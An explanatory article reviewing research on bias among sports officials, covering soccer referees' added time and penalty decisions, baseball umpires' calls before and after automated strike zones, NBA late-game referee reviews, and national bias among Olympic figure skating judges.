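If some of the bias remains in an empty stadium, something other than the crowd must cause it. Békés and colleagues propose the host club, whose staff look after the referee all day and whose star players and manager protest against decisions they dislike.

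Their evidence is that stronger clubs benefited more. When the home team finished the season in the top six, referees added 23 seconds more if it trailed by a goal than if it led by one. For other home teams, the difference was 11 seconds. The estimate rose to about 30 seconds when the best team in a league hosted the worst, and fell to roughly zero when the worst hosted the best. The pattern held when the researchers measured a club's strength by revenue, the market value of its players or a rating based on past results.

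*The influence of referee bias on extra time in elite soccer matches* reported a similar tendency in the 380 matches of Spain's 2014/15 season. In close games, referees tended to add more time when the stronger team was behind and less when it was ahead.

German referees have also favoured prestigious clubs in decisions about goals and penalties. Across about 12,200 cases in which a team deserved a goal or a penalty, referees were 2 percentage points more likely to award it when the team ranked above its opponent in the league's all-time table. These cases excluded debatable decisions, so the favouritism extended to calls with a right answer.

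These results do not show how strong clubs influence referees. Békés and colleagues did not measure hospitality or protests, and strong teams may play differently in the last minutes in ways that the data do not capture. They did test whether referees gain by favoring strong clubs, which play in the Champions League and the Europa League, where referees most want to work. The more biased referees were no more likely to get matches in those competitions. Referees may also favor strong clubs because they fear criticism, since a mistake that hurts a famous club attracts far more press coverage than one that hurts a small club.

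### Evening out earlier decisions

Referees sometimes depart from the rules to avoid looking biased. After Juventus played Bologna in August 2023, Bologna's team manager asked the referee why he had not given Bologna a penalty. According to an Italian newspaper, the referee answered that he had already denied one to Juventus.

Morabito and Scoppa describe this behaviour with a simple model in which a referee dislikes both making mistakes and treating the teams unequally. A referee who cared only about mistakes would give a penalty whenever a foul was more likely than not. Suppose instead that the referee's dislike is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for favouring one team by one penalty, and that the dislike of imbalance grows with the square of the imbalance. The referee will then give the first penalty only if the probability of a foul is above 60 percent. After that, the threshold falls to 40 percent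 for the other team, because a penalty would restore the balance, and rises to 80 percent for the same team. An incident with a 70 percent chance of being a foul would then earn a penalty only for the other team.

To test the model, Morabito and Scoppa divided each of their 21,420 matches into 100 intervals of about a minute. They compared each decision with the referee's earlier ones, allowing for the score, shots, fouls and the strength of the teams. Home teams received about 18 penalties per 100 matches. An earlier penalty for the home team lowered its chance of getting one later by 4.4 percentage points over a full match, while an earlier penalty for the visitors raised that chance by 4.3 points. Visiting teams showed the same pattern with smaller changes, and so did red and yellow cards.

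Players could produce some of this themselves, for example if defenders became more careful after conceding a penalty. Plessner and Betsch ruled that out in a 2001 experiment by having referees and players judge 20 recorded incidents. Participants were less likely to give a team a penalty in an ambiguous scene if they had already given it one, and more likely to give one to its opponent.

Morabito and Scoppa found no significant difference in this tendency between matches expected to be close, based on betting odds, and matches with a clear favourite. The tendency was also at least as strong in matches played without a crowd as in matches with one.

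Evening out calls does not cancel a general preference for the home team, and it creates new errors. If the first penalty was correct, the referee may later deny the same team another it deserves. Evening out also makes bias harder to detect, because a referee who wrongly favours one team early and makes up for it later will have balanced totals at the end.

### Bias in less important decisions

In *The Iron Curtain and Referee Bias in International Football*, Dagaev, Paklina and colleagues (2021) examined 1,332 matches between European national teams from 2002 to 2016 to see whether referees' decisions reflected the division of Europe during the Cold War. The bias they found seemed to be greater in yellow cards than in penalties and red cards, although we would expect the reverse if referees were biased mainly where they could change the result.

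Dagaev and colleagues found that referees from formerly communist countries favoured teams from countries that had never been communist. These referees gave visiting teams 15 percent more yellow cards when the home team came from a never-communist country, and 14 percent fewer when the visiting team came from one. Referees from never-communist countries showed no comparable preference. The evidence of bias in red cards was weak, and there was no significant effect on penalties or results. The researchers concluded that the bias was greatest in the least important decisions.

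The ranking is less certain than it sounds, because important decisions are also rare. Visiting teams averaged two yellow cards a match, but received a red card in only about 10 percent of matches and a penalty in 7 percent. Home teams received a red card in 7 percent. The estimated effects on red cards, 6 and 7 percentage points, were very large compared with how often teams received them, but fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance because there were so few red cards. The study therefore gives good evidence of bias in minor decisions but cannot show that major ones were free of it. It also did not separate yellow cards in close matches from those in lopsided ones.

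A biased referee can also use minor decisions to influence later matches. Dohmen and Sauermann describe research by Boeri and Severgnini on match-rigging in Italy's 2004/05 season, which affected matches with apparently little at stake as well as important ones. For example, a referee could get a star player suspended for the next match. Checking only close matches for corruption would have missed this.

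### How often do the extra minutes change a result?

It is much easier to measure biased added time than to find a match result that it changed. Békés and colleagues report that teams losing after 90 minutes go on to draw or win in 7 percent of matches. Added time averages 253 seconds in their data. If a comeback is equally likely in each of those seconds, 13 more seconds would raise its chance by 7 × 13/253, or about 0.36 percentage points.

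The 0.36 percent chance of a changed result applies only when one goal separates the teams. In Morabito and Scoppa's data, the home team trailed by a goal after 90 minutes in about 17 percent of all matches and led by a goal in about 22 percent. Referees added 13 seconds more when the home team trailed than when it led, so the 13 seconds should be counted once, not once for each situation. If the whole difference comes from adding time when the home team trails, the bias changes the result in 0.17 × 0.36 percent of matches, or about one in 1,600. If it comes from cutting time when the home team leads, the figure is about one in 1,300. A league of 20 teams plays 380 matches a season, so the bias would change one result every three or four seasons.

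The 7 percent is the most uncertain part of this estimate. If it includes teams losing by two or more goals, which rarely recover, the chance of a comeback from one goal down could be nearly twice as high. Trailing teams may also score more often in the final seconds, when they send every player forward. Even doubled, the estimate would be below one result per season.

Békés and colleagues estimate a much larger effect. They calculate that a 30-second bias gives an influential team a 0.7 percent chance of a better result, which is worth 1.3 points on average, and multiply by 38 matches to get almost 0.4 points a season. But the bias helps a team only at home and only when one goal separates the sides. A team that trailed by a goal in 17 percent of its 19 home matches would benefit in about three matches a season, for a gain of about 0.03 points. Using their figure of $6.5 million per point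 for Manchester United, the bias would be worth about $200,000 a season instead of $2.5 million.

The older Spanish bias of 113 seconds would have mattered more. If the chance of scoring per second were the same, it would change about two results in a 380-match season.

The modern effect is small, which explains why Riedl and colleagues found a clear 18-second bias in Germany but no significant effect on the number of goals. A bias of that size would be expected to change only three or four results in the 3,366 matches of eleven Bundesliga seasons, too few to detect among the ordinary variation in scores.

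Biased calls on disputed penalties could change many more results than biased added time, although added time gives a cleaner measure of a referee's bias. A penalty produces a goal about 75 to 80 percent of the time. If bias gave home teams one extra penalty per 100 matches, it would add about 0.75 goals, while biased added time changes fewer than 0.1 results over the same number of matches. Not every goal changes a result, but many do because soccer has so few.

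## Do baseball umpires and basketball referees bend mainly the borderline calls?

Baseball studies can show whether bias grows as the right answer becomes less clear, which the soccer studies cannot do because nobody can say exactly how much time a referee should have added. Cameras measure where each pitch crosses the plate, so researchers can take pitches that crossed at almost the same point and check whether umpires called them differently depending on the batter, the catcher or the count.

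Cho and Lee did this with 1,203,755 pitches from South Korea's top league between 2021 and 2026. Batters let 657,201 of them pass, which left the call to a human umpire until the end of 2023 and to a machine from 2024. The machine's rule uses only the path of the ball and the batter's height, so the count and the batter's fame cannot affect its calls. If star batters got fewer strikes because umpires favoured them, the gap should vanish in 2024, but if it came from a measurement flaw, it should remain.

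Cho and Lee divided the area around the plate into cells about 3 centimetres wide and slightly taller than that, and compared calls only within the same cell and season to hold location fixed. They also controlled for differences between pitchers and between umpires. They used 2022 and 2023 as the baseline for human umpires because the league told umpires to call a wider zone starting in 2022. The table shows their results for about 200,000 border pitches, which are those close to the edge of the machine's zone.

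| Circumstance | Compared with | Difference in the chance of a strike, human umpires | Change under the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batter ahead in the count (2–0, 3–0 or 3–1) | Neutral counts | +6.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Two strikes | Neutral counts | −6.7 points | +6.9 points |
| Star batter | Other batters | −1.5 points | +1.1 points |
| Home batter | Visiting batters | +0.2 points (not significant) | −0.1 points (not significant) |

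The ball-strike count did not affect human umpires' calls on pitches well inside the strike zone. This is the clearest evidence in either sport that circumstances affect ambiguous calls but not clear ones.

A constant bias would also change mainly the borderline calls, so this pattern does not show that umpires pick out borderline pitches as a safe place to bend the rules. Suppose an umpire moves the edge of the zone inwards by 7 millimetres whenever the batter has two strikes. In the American data of Lee and colleagues, the chance of a strike rises from 27 to 73 percent over about 5 centimetres. If the chance changes that steeply, the shift would lower it by about 7 percentage points for a pitch on the edge of the umpire's zone, 1.4 points for one 7.5 centimetres inside it, and 0.2 points for one 12.5 centimetres inside.

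### Why the count changes the call

The count effect helps whichever of the pitcher and batter is behind in the count, so it favours neither team. Soccer referees similarly add time for whichever team is losing.

American umpires also call a smaller strike zone with two strikes and a larger one with three balls. Green and Daniels found this in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, which analysed more than a million pitches from 2009 to 2011. In the corners of the zone, a two-strike count lowered the chance of a called strike by as much as 19 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in later seasons, with the largest zone at 3–0 and the smallest at 0–2.

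One explanation is that umpires dislike ending a batter's turn, so they prefer the call that lets it continue. This fits the medium-sized zone at 3–2, where either call ends the turn. Cho and Lee's figures are not a clean test of this idea, because their group of counts favouring the batter includes 2–0, where neither call would end the turn.

Another explanation is that umpires expect certain pitches. A pitcher behind 3–0 usually aims for the zone, because another ball would walk the batter, while a pitcher ahead 0–2 often throws outside it to tempt the batter to swing. If unsure umpires lean towards the call that is usual for the count, the bias is perceptual and should shrink as they learn to see pitches more clearly. *The psychophysics of homeplate umpire calls* (Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone, 2024) studied about three million calls by 121 umpires and found that monitoring, training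 and feedback improved the umpires' perceptual skill, but that several biases persisted. That counts against a purely perceptual explanation, although a bias can shrink without disappearing.

Green and Daniels found that umpires are also reluctant to call two strikes in a row. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that umpires, asylum judges and loan officers all tend to avoid repeating their last decision. The tendency was stronger after a long run of identical decisions and when the decision-maker had less incentive to be accurate. Soccer referees' habit of evening out penalties looks similar, and Morabito and Scoppa attributed it to a dislike of treating teams unequally. Chen and colleagues think the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a second strike is less likely because the last pitch was one, explains their own evidence better than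 a wish to be fair.

### Star batters and home teams

Unlike the count effect, favouritism towards stars helps particular players. Cho and Lee defined a star as a batter whose on-base percentage, the share of turns at bat in which he reached base, was in the top fifth among regular batters the season before. On border pitches, umpires called strikes against stars 1.2 percentage points less often than against other batters in 2022 and 1.8 points less often in 2023. Under the machine, the gap was never more than 0.4 points.

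The result depends on how precisely the researchers control for pitch location. When they use cells 6 centimetres wide, the machine's effect on the gap falls from 1.1 points to 0.7 and is no longer statistically significant. The effect also falls, to about half a point, when only the top tenth of batters count as stars. If umpires were deferring to reputation, the most famous batters should have lost the most, but there are too few of them for a precise estimate.

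American data make the favouritism more believable. Lee and colleagues sorted players by how often they had been selected for the annual All-Star Game. Before Major League Baseball let players challenge calls in 2026, batters with more selections generally had a smaller strike zone, and pitchers with more selections tended to get a larger one. But for batters, at least, umpires may be making an inference rather than showing favouritism. A batter with a high on-base percentage is usually good at not swinging at pitches outside the zone, so an unsure umpire might take his decision not to swing as a sign that the pitch was a ball.

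Korean umpires showed no sign of favouring the home team, and Cho and Lee's estimate is precise enough to rule out an advantage of a full percentage point on border pitches. American umpires do seem to have a small home bias. *Umpire Home Bias in Major League Baseball* (Hsu, 2024) found that from 2010 to 2019, umpires judged pitches outside the strike zone more accurately, and pitches inside it less accurately, when the home team was batting. Both differences help the home side. In Jerry Kim and Brayden King's study of the 2008 and 2009 seasons, umpires wrongly called strikes on 13.3 percent of home pitchers' throws outside the zone and 12.6 percent of visiting pitchers', according to The Society Pages (2014).

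Crowds may explain some of the bias among American officials. *Attendance and Home Team Bias in Major League Baseball Umpire Decisions* covers 22,738 games from 2015 to 2024 and reports that calls favoured the home team more when the ballpark was fuller. It found no systematic home bias in the 2020 regular season, which teams played without spectators. The 2020 result is better evidence than the attendance pattern because, as in soccer, successful teams draw bigger crowds.

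### What a catcher can do to a call

A catcher can sometimes turn a ball into a strike by receiving it smoothly, a skill called framing. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Pitch Framing*, Deshpande and Wyner (2017) describe two pitches from a 2015 playoff game between New York and Houston. Both just missed the same bottom corner of the strike zone, but the umpire called Houston's pitch a strike and New York's a ball. Deshpande and Wyner asked how much Houston's catcher, Jason Castro, contributed to the difference.

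We cannot answer that from one pair of pitches, since the umpire might have called the same pitch differently another time. Cho and Lee therefore looked for catchers who repeatedly got extra strikes. They split each season into two halves made up of alternating games, and estimated each catcher's effect separately in each half by comparing him with teammates who caught the same pitchers, again allowing for location. If framing were luck, a catcher's results in one half would not predict his results in the other. Under human umpires, the correlation between the halves was between 0.60 and 0.81, and a catcher's effect in one season also predicted his effect in the next. After a machine began calling the pitches, Cho and Lee could not distinguish either correlation from zero.

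Before 2024, a catcher one standard deviation better than his teammates' average at framing, or catching a pitch so that it looks like a strike, got roughly one extra strike for every hundred pitches that batters didn't swing at. That was worth about 4.5 runs a season, or about 33 changed calls. Framing therefore mattered more than being a star batter, although the umpire had no reason to prefer one catcher to another. This kind of bias requires only ambiguous evidence and something that makes the evidence look better.

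### Why big shifts at the edge add up to a few runs

Cho and Lee multiply the number of changed calls by the value of each, which gives small totals because few calls change. Korean batters let about three border pitches pass in every four plate appearances, so a star with 550 plate appearances a season takes about 420 of them. If umpires are 1.5 percentage points less likely to call each one a strike, they change about six calls. At 0.135 runs per call, his team gains about 0.8 runs a season. This rough estimate is close to the 0.9 runs that Cho and Lee calculated from the pitches star batters actually took and the value of a strike in each count.

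Even a much larger bias can have little effect if the pitches it affects are rare. When a left-handed pitcher faced a left-handed batter, human umpires called strikes on only 21.5 percent of pitches just off the inside edge, compared with 32 to 43 percent in other match-ups. The machine raised that rate by 20.7 percentage points. But batters let such a pitch go by without swinging only once every 16 plate appearances, so the change added one strike per 80 or so plate appearances. Across all pitch locations, the machine added one strike per 23 plate appearances in this match-up, more than in any other.

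The batter's height made a similar difference. Human umpires put the top of the zone at about 102 centimetres for the shortest batters and 105 for the tallest, while the machine raised it to 110 for the tallest group. Under the machine, taller batters got noticeably more strikes on high pitches. But an extra 10 centimetres of height had no detectable effect on how often a batter reached two strikes, and the data rule out an effect much larger than 2 percentage points.

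*Batter Up, Bias Down* (Song, Kang and Paulsen, University of Michigan, 2026) suggests that favouritism was worth more to stars. It found that star hitters' results got worse after the machine arrived, and attributed the decline to lost favouritism. Cho and Lee reply that the study used 2023 as its only season with human umpires. When they did the same, the value of star batters' plate appearances fell about four times as much as when they also included 2022. The lost calls could account for less than a tenth of that larger decline. Most of it probably reflects an unusually good 2023 for the stars.

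A single call has little effect on a baseball game, because a strike is a small part of a plate appearance, which is a small part of the game. But when an AI grader compares two answers, its one call decides the result, so the same bias of 1.5 or 6 percentage points on near-ties would change 1.5 or 6 percent of those results.

Measuring bias in runs also ignores the state of the game. Cho and Lee value a strike by its effect on scoring, so a strike when the score is 10–0 has the same value as one when the score is 2–1, if the ball-strike count is the same. Their total would therefore miss a bias that umpires showed only on the pitches most likely to decide a game.

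### Race and scrutiny

*Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether umpires favour pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, and whether they do so less when people are watching. It covered about 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008, when some Major League ballparks had QuesTec, a camera system that recorded pitches and so made an umpire's mistakes easier to find.

According to Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking*, a review of the research by the economist Michael Wenz, umpires called strikes on 32.0 percent of pitches when they and the pitcher were of the same race or ethnicity, and on 31.5 percent when they were not. The overall difference was not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the game situation and the people involved. In ballparks without QuesTec, however, a pitcher who matched the umpire was 0.59 percentage points more likely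 to get a strike. QuesTec reduced that advantage by 1.07 points, more than eliminating it.

The advantage was also weaker under other kinds of scrutiny, such as in front of large crowds and when a batter had two strikes or three balls, so that the next call could end his turn. Calls that can end a turn are usually the most valuable, so an umpire trying to fix outcomes would show more bias on them. The result instead fits an umpire who fears exposure and has no stake in who wins, because these calls also attract the most attention and he has little to gain from biasing them.

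Even without QuesTec, the bias was about one extra strike every two games for a team whose pitchers matched the umpire. Parsons and colleagues thought its indirect effects were larger. They reported that pitchers who expected an unfavourable umpire threw more pitches that left little room for judgement, such as fastballs over the middle of the plate. These pitches are easier to hit, but they are also easier to call as strikes, so the pitchers' caution could hide some of the umpire's bias.

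Later studies had trouble finding the effect. Scott Tainsky, Brian Mills and Jason Winfree looked at pitches from 1997 to 2008 and found a similar difference of about half a point in their simplest analysis, but it disappeared when they allowed for each umpire's and each pitcher's usual rate of called strikes. Parsons and colleagues had also allowed for these, but they gave every umpire and pitcher two usual rates, one for ballparks with QuesTec and one for the rest. Both choices are reasonable, since people may have reacted to the cameras in different ways, but the finding is fragile because it depends on which one the researcher makes.

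Jeff Hamrick and John Rasp used more than 13 million pitches from 1989 to 2010 to test whether any racial bias in umpires' calls changed with the count, the use of the QuesTec pitch-tracking system, attendance or the score. Their study is the most direct test in baseball of whether a close score increases bias. In their full analysis, none of these factors made a significant difference.

These studies cover many pitches but few minority umpires, so they have less statistical power than they appear to. Mills's paper counted about 2,550 pitches thrown by Black pitchers and called by Black umpires between 2004 and 2008. One umpire, Laz Diaz, made about a tenth of all the calls by minority umpires, and the two research teams classified him differently.

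None of the main tests held pitch location fixed as Cho and Lee did. Mills said he had also done so with tracking data from later seasons and found no significant racial bias. He pointed out that cameras were recording every pitch by then, so Parsons and colleagues would have predicted the same result. Tanji also used tracking data and found favouritism by region instead of race. Umpires from North America favoured North American pitchers facing batters from elsewhere, and Tanji estimated the batters' loss at about $130,000 over three years.

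The evidence on race is too unstable to show that scrutiny removes bias, and it doesn't support the idea that umpires reserve their bias for the pitches that matter most.

### The last two minutes of NBA games

Since 2015, the National Basketball Association (NBA) has published reviews of its referees' decisions in the last two minutes of games in which the teams were within five points. The reviews list correct calls, wrong calls, and fouls or other violations that the referees missed. They also name the player who benefited or suffered, so anyone can add up the mistakes for and against each team.

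*Implicit Biases in Refereeing* (Pelechrinis, 2022) examined referees' mistakes over eight seasons. A team might benefit from mistakes by luck, or because it tends to commit violations that referees often miss. To allow for this, Pelechrinis simulated the same incidents many times, with referees making each kind of mistake at its usual rate regardless of the team. The home teams' net advantage in the real games was about 146 mistakes larger than in the simulations, or roughly 18 a season across the whole league.

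Nearly all of this advantage came from the seasons up to 2019. From 2020 to 2022, home teams gained only about nine mistakes, which could easily be chance. Missing crowds may explain some of the drop, but arenas were empty for only part of this period. The NBA finished the 2020 season and began the next one without fans, but most of the 2020 season took place before the pandemic, and fans were back by 2022. The league also began allowing coaches to challenge a call in 2020, which may have made referees more careful.

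The reviews also suggest that some players get favourable treatment. Of 106 players with enough incidents to analyse, 12 benefited from mistakes significantly more than the simulations predicted. Chance alone would produce about five such players, and the probability of 12 or more is only 0.7 percent. The 12 included several stars, such as Chris Paul and Dwyane Wade, but not LeBron James or Stephen Curry, so fame alone doesn't explain the pattern well.

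Most of the referees' mistakes were violations they didn't call. More than 95 percent of the calls they made were correct, but they missed about a fifth of the violations. They penalised only about a quarter of travelling violations, which involve moving illegally with the ball, and 3 percent of violations in which a defender stood too long near the basket. Enforcing that last rule only requires counting to three seconds, so referees seem to use discretion at the end of a close game even on calls that are not very ambiguous. Like umpires who avoid ending a batter's turn, they may prefer not to interrupt play.

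The NBA reviews cover only the final minutes of close games. They therefore cannot show that referees favour the home team especially in close games, although they are sometimes treated as evidence of this. If the reviews found that home teams gained one extra mistake per hundred decisions, the bias in earlier minutes and one-sided games could still be the same, twice as large or zero. To find out, the league's reviewers would have to examine a random sample of those minutes and games by the same standard.

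The reviews also do not record how hard each decision was. They count a missed foul as one mistake whether it was a slight touch that the referee could not see or an obvious push in front of him. So they do not show whether home teams gained mainly from borderline calls either.

Playoff games have higher stakes, so comparing them with regular-season games is a partial test of whether stakes affect the home advantage in mistakes. Over the eight seasons, that advantage was 7 percentage points in the playoffs and 1.2 points in the regular season. Higher stakes might explain the difference, but so might louder crowds. Stronger teams also host more of the playoff games, which might matter because the soccer evidence suggests that referees favour strong clubs.

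### Ambiguous calls or decisive moments?

Only one result in baseball points clearly towards bias in decisive moments. Greenemeier's *Umpires Show Bias for Stars and Strikes* reports that in Kim and King's data on more than 700,000 pitches, the umpires' bias often showed in a game's most important moments. Parsons and colleagues found the opposite for racial bias, and Hamrick and Rasp found no effect of the score. All three findings could be right because they concern different biases. An umpire might give a star the benefit of the doubt when a call matters because a mistake against the star would cause more outrage, while no such pressure favours a pitcher of the umpire's own race.

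Baseball therefore supports the claim that bias is concentrated in ambiguous calls. The count, the catcher and probably the batter's reputation all affect calls on pitches near the edge of the strike zone, and the machine removed most or all of each effect. The best evidence that bias is concentrated in close games is still the time that soccer referees add, and baseball and the NBA reviews add little to it.

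## Do judges on a panel mark down their favourite's closest rivals?

At the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the ice dance title by 1.43 points over Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States. The French couple won the first programme, the rhythm dance, by 0.46 points and the second, the free dance, by 0.97. According to Liu and Shen, the French judge's marks in the free dance put the French couple 7.71 points ahead, while five of the other eight judges preferred the Americans.

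A judge can create such a gap by marking the favourite up or by marking the rival down. The official free dance marks, in ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), show that the French judge did both. The sheet numbers the judges instead of naming them, but only one judge's marks produce a gap of 7.71. Those marks alone would have given the French couple about 137.5 points, 1.8 more than their official score, and the Americans about 129.7, 4.9 fewer than theirs. The judge also put the Canadians, who finished third, about 5 points below their official score, and the next three couples about 2 points below theirs.

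These marks look like a penalty on close rivals, but the same judge's marks in the rhythm dance look less like one. On the ISU's sheet of the same name for that dance, the judge scored the French couple about 3.2 points above the official score, the Americans 2.1 below it, and the Canadians almost exactly at it.

Ice dance leaves judges a lot of discretion. Golden Skate's *France's Fournier Beaudry and Cizeron prevail in razor-tight Olympic showdown* (2026) reported that Cizeron made a slight error on a twizzle, a fast travelling turn on one foot. The judges' marks for the couple's twizzles ranged from 0 to 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, and the French judge gave a 3.

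The ISU defended the result, telling the news agency AP that judges on a panel normally give a range of scores and that it had "full confidence in the scores given". The other eight judges did vary widely in the free dance, with gaps from about 4 points in the Americans' favour to about 4 in the French couple's, and an average close to zero. The French judge's gap of 7.71 points was well outside that range.

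An American judge also marked the free dance, but not the rhythm dance. The sheet does not identify the American judge's marks, so we cannot work out that judge's gap. Liu and Shen's simulations, which used the real judges' marks, suggest that this judge leaned towards the Americans. The French couple won the free dance on 64 percent of simulated panels with neither the French nor the American judge, but on only 49 percent of those with the American judge but not the French one.

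### What happens without the French judge's marks

The Americans would have won gold without the French judge's marks, as AP wrote, but only if those marks are left out of both dances. They then take the title by about 0.5 points. If only the judge's free dance marks are left out, the Americans win that dance by about 0.1, but the French couple keep the title by about 0.4. Both calculations drop the highest and lowest of the remaining eight marks, as the ISU does with the full nine.

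The French judge's marks therefore decided the title, given how everyone else marked. This does not prove that the judge was dishonest or that the Americans skated better. When a contest is this close, removing a judge who strongly preferred the winner will often reverse the result. Removing the judge who most preferred the Americans would have widened the French lead in the free dance from 0.97 points to about 1.8. A fairer test would use a different ninth judge, but nobody knows how that judge would have marked.

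The French judge had shown the same preference before. AP reported that in the free dance at the Grand Prix Final in December 2025, the judge put the Americans only narrowly ahead, although the French couple had received two deductions, one for a fall. The Americans' official lead in that dance was 4.99 points, according to ISU's *Ice Dance* (2025). A preference that lasts from one competition to the next could be deliberate favouritism or sincere admiration for the couple's style. Telling the two apart takes many more judges and performances.

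### Strategy or shared taste?

Liu and Shen's data cover 23,254 performances and 620 judges over ten seasons, starting in 2016/17, just after the ISU ended anonymous judging. For each performance, they calculated the score that each judge's marks alone would have produced, as a percentage of a top score for that event and season. They then compared it with the other judges' scores for the same performance, adjusting for how generous each judge usually was.

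On average, judges scored skaters from their own country 1.73 percent higher than the rest of the panel did. In ice dance the gap was about 2.7 percent, roughly twice as large as in the men's and women's events. That is about 3.6 points in a free dance where the top scores are around 135.

The premium was also largest where marks depended most on a judge's own interpretation. In the men's free skate, for example, it was 3.0 percent of the available range for step and choreographic sequences and 1.8 percent for single jumps. This resembles the baseball evidence that context mainly affects calls on ambiguous pitches, although skating has no camera measurement of the right mark.

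Shared taste alone cannot explain why the premium falls during a competition with a random start order. In the first programmes that Liu and Shen used for this test, the premium fell from 1.99 percent for the first starter to 1.29 percent for the last. If taste and familiarity have the same effect throughout a competition, they can explain at most 1.29 percentage points of the 1.64 percent average premium. Strategy is one possible reason for the rest.

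Alternatively, judges may be less certain early in a competition, when they have seen few skaters to compare. An honest judge might then rely more on what they already know about a compatriot. This perceptual bias would also shrink as the competition went on.

There is some evidence that judges do become more certain. In the second programme, the spread of the panel's marks for composition, presentation and skating skills was 16 percent smaller for the last fifth of skaters than for the first fifth. In the simple model of perceptual bias, a grader combines what they see with what they expect. If the spread measures the judges' uncertainty, this model implies that the premium should have fallen by at most about 30 percent. On those marks it fell by more than half, from 2.60 to 1.16 percent, so greater certainty probably explains only part of the decline. The comparison is rough, though, because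 the later skaters in a second programme are also the better ones.

### Lower marks for rivals

Liu and Shen counted a skater as a close rival if they came from a different country and started within three places of the judge's compatriot. Earlier research had usually defined rivals by where they finished, but a penalty can change where a competitor finishes. That research was also inconclusive. Liu and Shen cite a study that found a penalty on close rivals in gymnastics at the 1984 Olympics, a later gymnastics study that found almost none, and a dressage study that found no significant penalty.

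Start order is a useful guide to rivalry in the second programme because skaters appear in roughly the reverse order of their results in the first, so neighbours in the start list are usually neighbours in the standings. In these programmes, judges marked close rivals down by an average of 0.20 percent, about an eighth as much as they marked compatriots up.

The size of the penalty depended on whether marking down a rival could still help the judge's compatriot. Liu and Shen counted a compatriot who had already skated as still in contention if that skater was in the top three so far and had placed in the top eight in the first programme. The organisers announce scores after each performance, so judges know the standings when they mark the next skater.

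| When the rival skates | Compatriot's chances at that point | Effect on the judge's score for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before the compatriot | Not yet settled | −0.26 percent |
| After the compatriot | Still in contention | −0.26 percent |
| After the compatriot | Out of contention | +0.01 percent (not significant) |

If judges simply disliked the rivals' style of skating, they should have kept marking them down after their compatriot was out of contention. The penalty also grew with the compatriot's chances. It was close to zero when the compatriot skated first in the second programme, usually because they had done worst in the first. It rose to about half a percent when the compatriot skated last and was competing for a medal. In Milan, the French skated last in the free dance, just after the Canadians and then the Americans, so the French judge was marking both closest rivals in the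 situation where Liu and Shen would expect a large penalty.

The evidence for the penalty is weaker than that for the falling premium, because the start order in second programmes is not random. Judges whose compatriots are in contention also tend to come from strong skating countries and might differ from their colleagues in other ways. Liu and Shen controlled for the judge's country, the discipline and the season, and got similar results with other definitions of a close rival and of being in contention. In first programmes with a random start order, where starting next to someone does not make them a rival, they found a penalty of only 0.09 percent, which could be due to chance.

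A penalty from one judge is small, but a skater can face several. On average, 2.4 judges on a panel had a compatriot among the skater's close rivals. With three or four such judges in a second programme, the combined penalty was 36 to 48 percent of the premium one judge gives a compatriot.

The premium, unlike the penalty, persisted when little was at stake. Judges gave compatriots who skated first in a second programme, and so had almost no chance of a medal, a premium 0.7 percentage points larger than they gave compatriots who skated last. Judges who inflated marks only to affect who won medals would not do this, so much of the premium is probably a general preference for compatriots, although a judge might still care whether a compatriot finishes fifteenth or seventeenth.

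Judges also seemed to respond to who else was on the panel. In second programmes from 2018/19 to 2021/22, the premium for a compatriot was 0.42 percentage points larger when all of the skater's close rivals still to skate had a judge from their own country on the panel than when none did. A judge who expects colleagues to favour those rivals has a reason to raise the compatriot's marks in advance. Liu and Shen found no clear sign of this response after 2022.

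### How often a different panel would change the winner

Liu and Shen used their estimates to ask how the Milan results might have changed if the ISU had drawn different judges. Each event typically had a pool of thirteen judges. The ISU drew nine for the first programme, and the other four judged the second programme with five of the original nine. That allows 715 possible first panels and 126 possible second panels for each, or 90,090 combinations.

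In the simulation, judges who had actually marked a programme kept their marks, with a small adjustment depending on who else was on the new panel. For the other judges, Liu and Shen started from the average marks of the real judges who did not come from the top three couples' countries. They then added the estimated biases and, in some versions, random disagreement. The table shows how often the French couple won each dance when the simulation included the level of disagreement seen at the event.

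| Judges on the panel | French couple wins the rhythm dance | French couple wins the free dance |
|---|---|---|
| French judge, no American judge | 65% | 85% |
| Both | 42% | 75% |
| Neither | 24% | 64% |
| American judge, no French judge | 12% | 49% |

The actual rhythm dance panel included the French judge but not the American one, which was the best of the four arrangements for the French couple. Adding the French judge to a panel raised the couple's margin by about 0.9 points in the rhythm dance and 0.7 in the free dance. Dropping the highest and lowest marks did little to protect the Americans, because it removes only a small part of a typical judge's bias.

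Over both dances, these redraws changed the ice dance champion in 45 to 57 percent of cases, and they changed the women's champion in 20 to 27 percent. The men's and pairs champions never changed, because they had won by more than ten points.

Many of these changes would happen even with unbiased judges. In a separate simulation with honest disagreement but no bias, the ice dance title changed hands in 32 to 34 percent of redraws and the women's title in 14 to 19 percent. When both versions include disagreement, adding bias raises the ice dance figure by about 12 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the unbiased simulation treats the official scores as the couples' true quality, and those scores already include any bias of the real panel.

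Having a compatriot judge has a modest effect on real placements. After allowing for each skater's usual level and recent record, Liu and Shen found that skaters with a compatriot judge in both programmes finished about three-quarters of a place higher at championships and Olympics. They could not estimate the effect on reaching the podium precisely.

An official on the technical panel may affect a skater's score more than a judge does. The technical controller supervises the decisions about which moves a skater performed. When the controller came from the skater's country, the skater's score was 0.37 percent higher. A single judge's premium of 1.7 percent raises the average of nine marks by only about 0.2 percent. The evidence about technical controllers is weaker, but a small bias can do more damage when the panel does not average it with other people's decisions.

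### The premium has roughly halved

Between 2016/17 and 2025/26, the compatriot premium fell by 44 percent on total scores, 50 percent on marks for individual moves and 51 percent on marks for composition, presentation and skating skills. Most of the fall came in two steps.

The first was in 2018/19. The ISU had just suspended two Chinese judges for national bias at the 2018 Olympics, and had required the commission that reviews judges' marks to report suspected national bias at every competition. The second was in 2021/22, when the ISU gave reviewers more detailed instructions. They had to compare a judge's score for each skater with the same judge's scores for the two skaters placed just above and the two just below. Around that time, the ISU suspended a judge for a year for bias at the 2021 World Championships.

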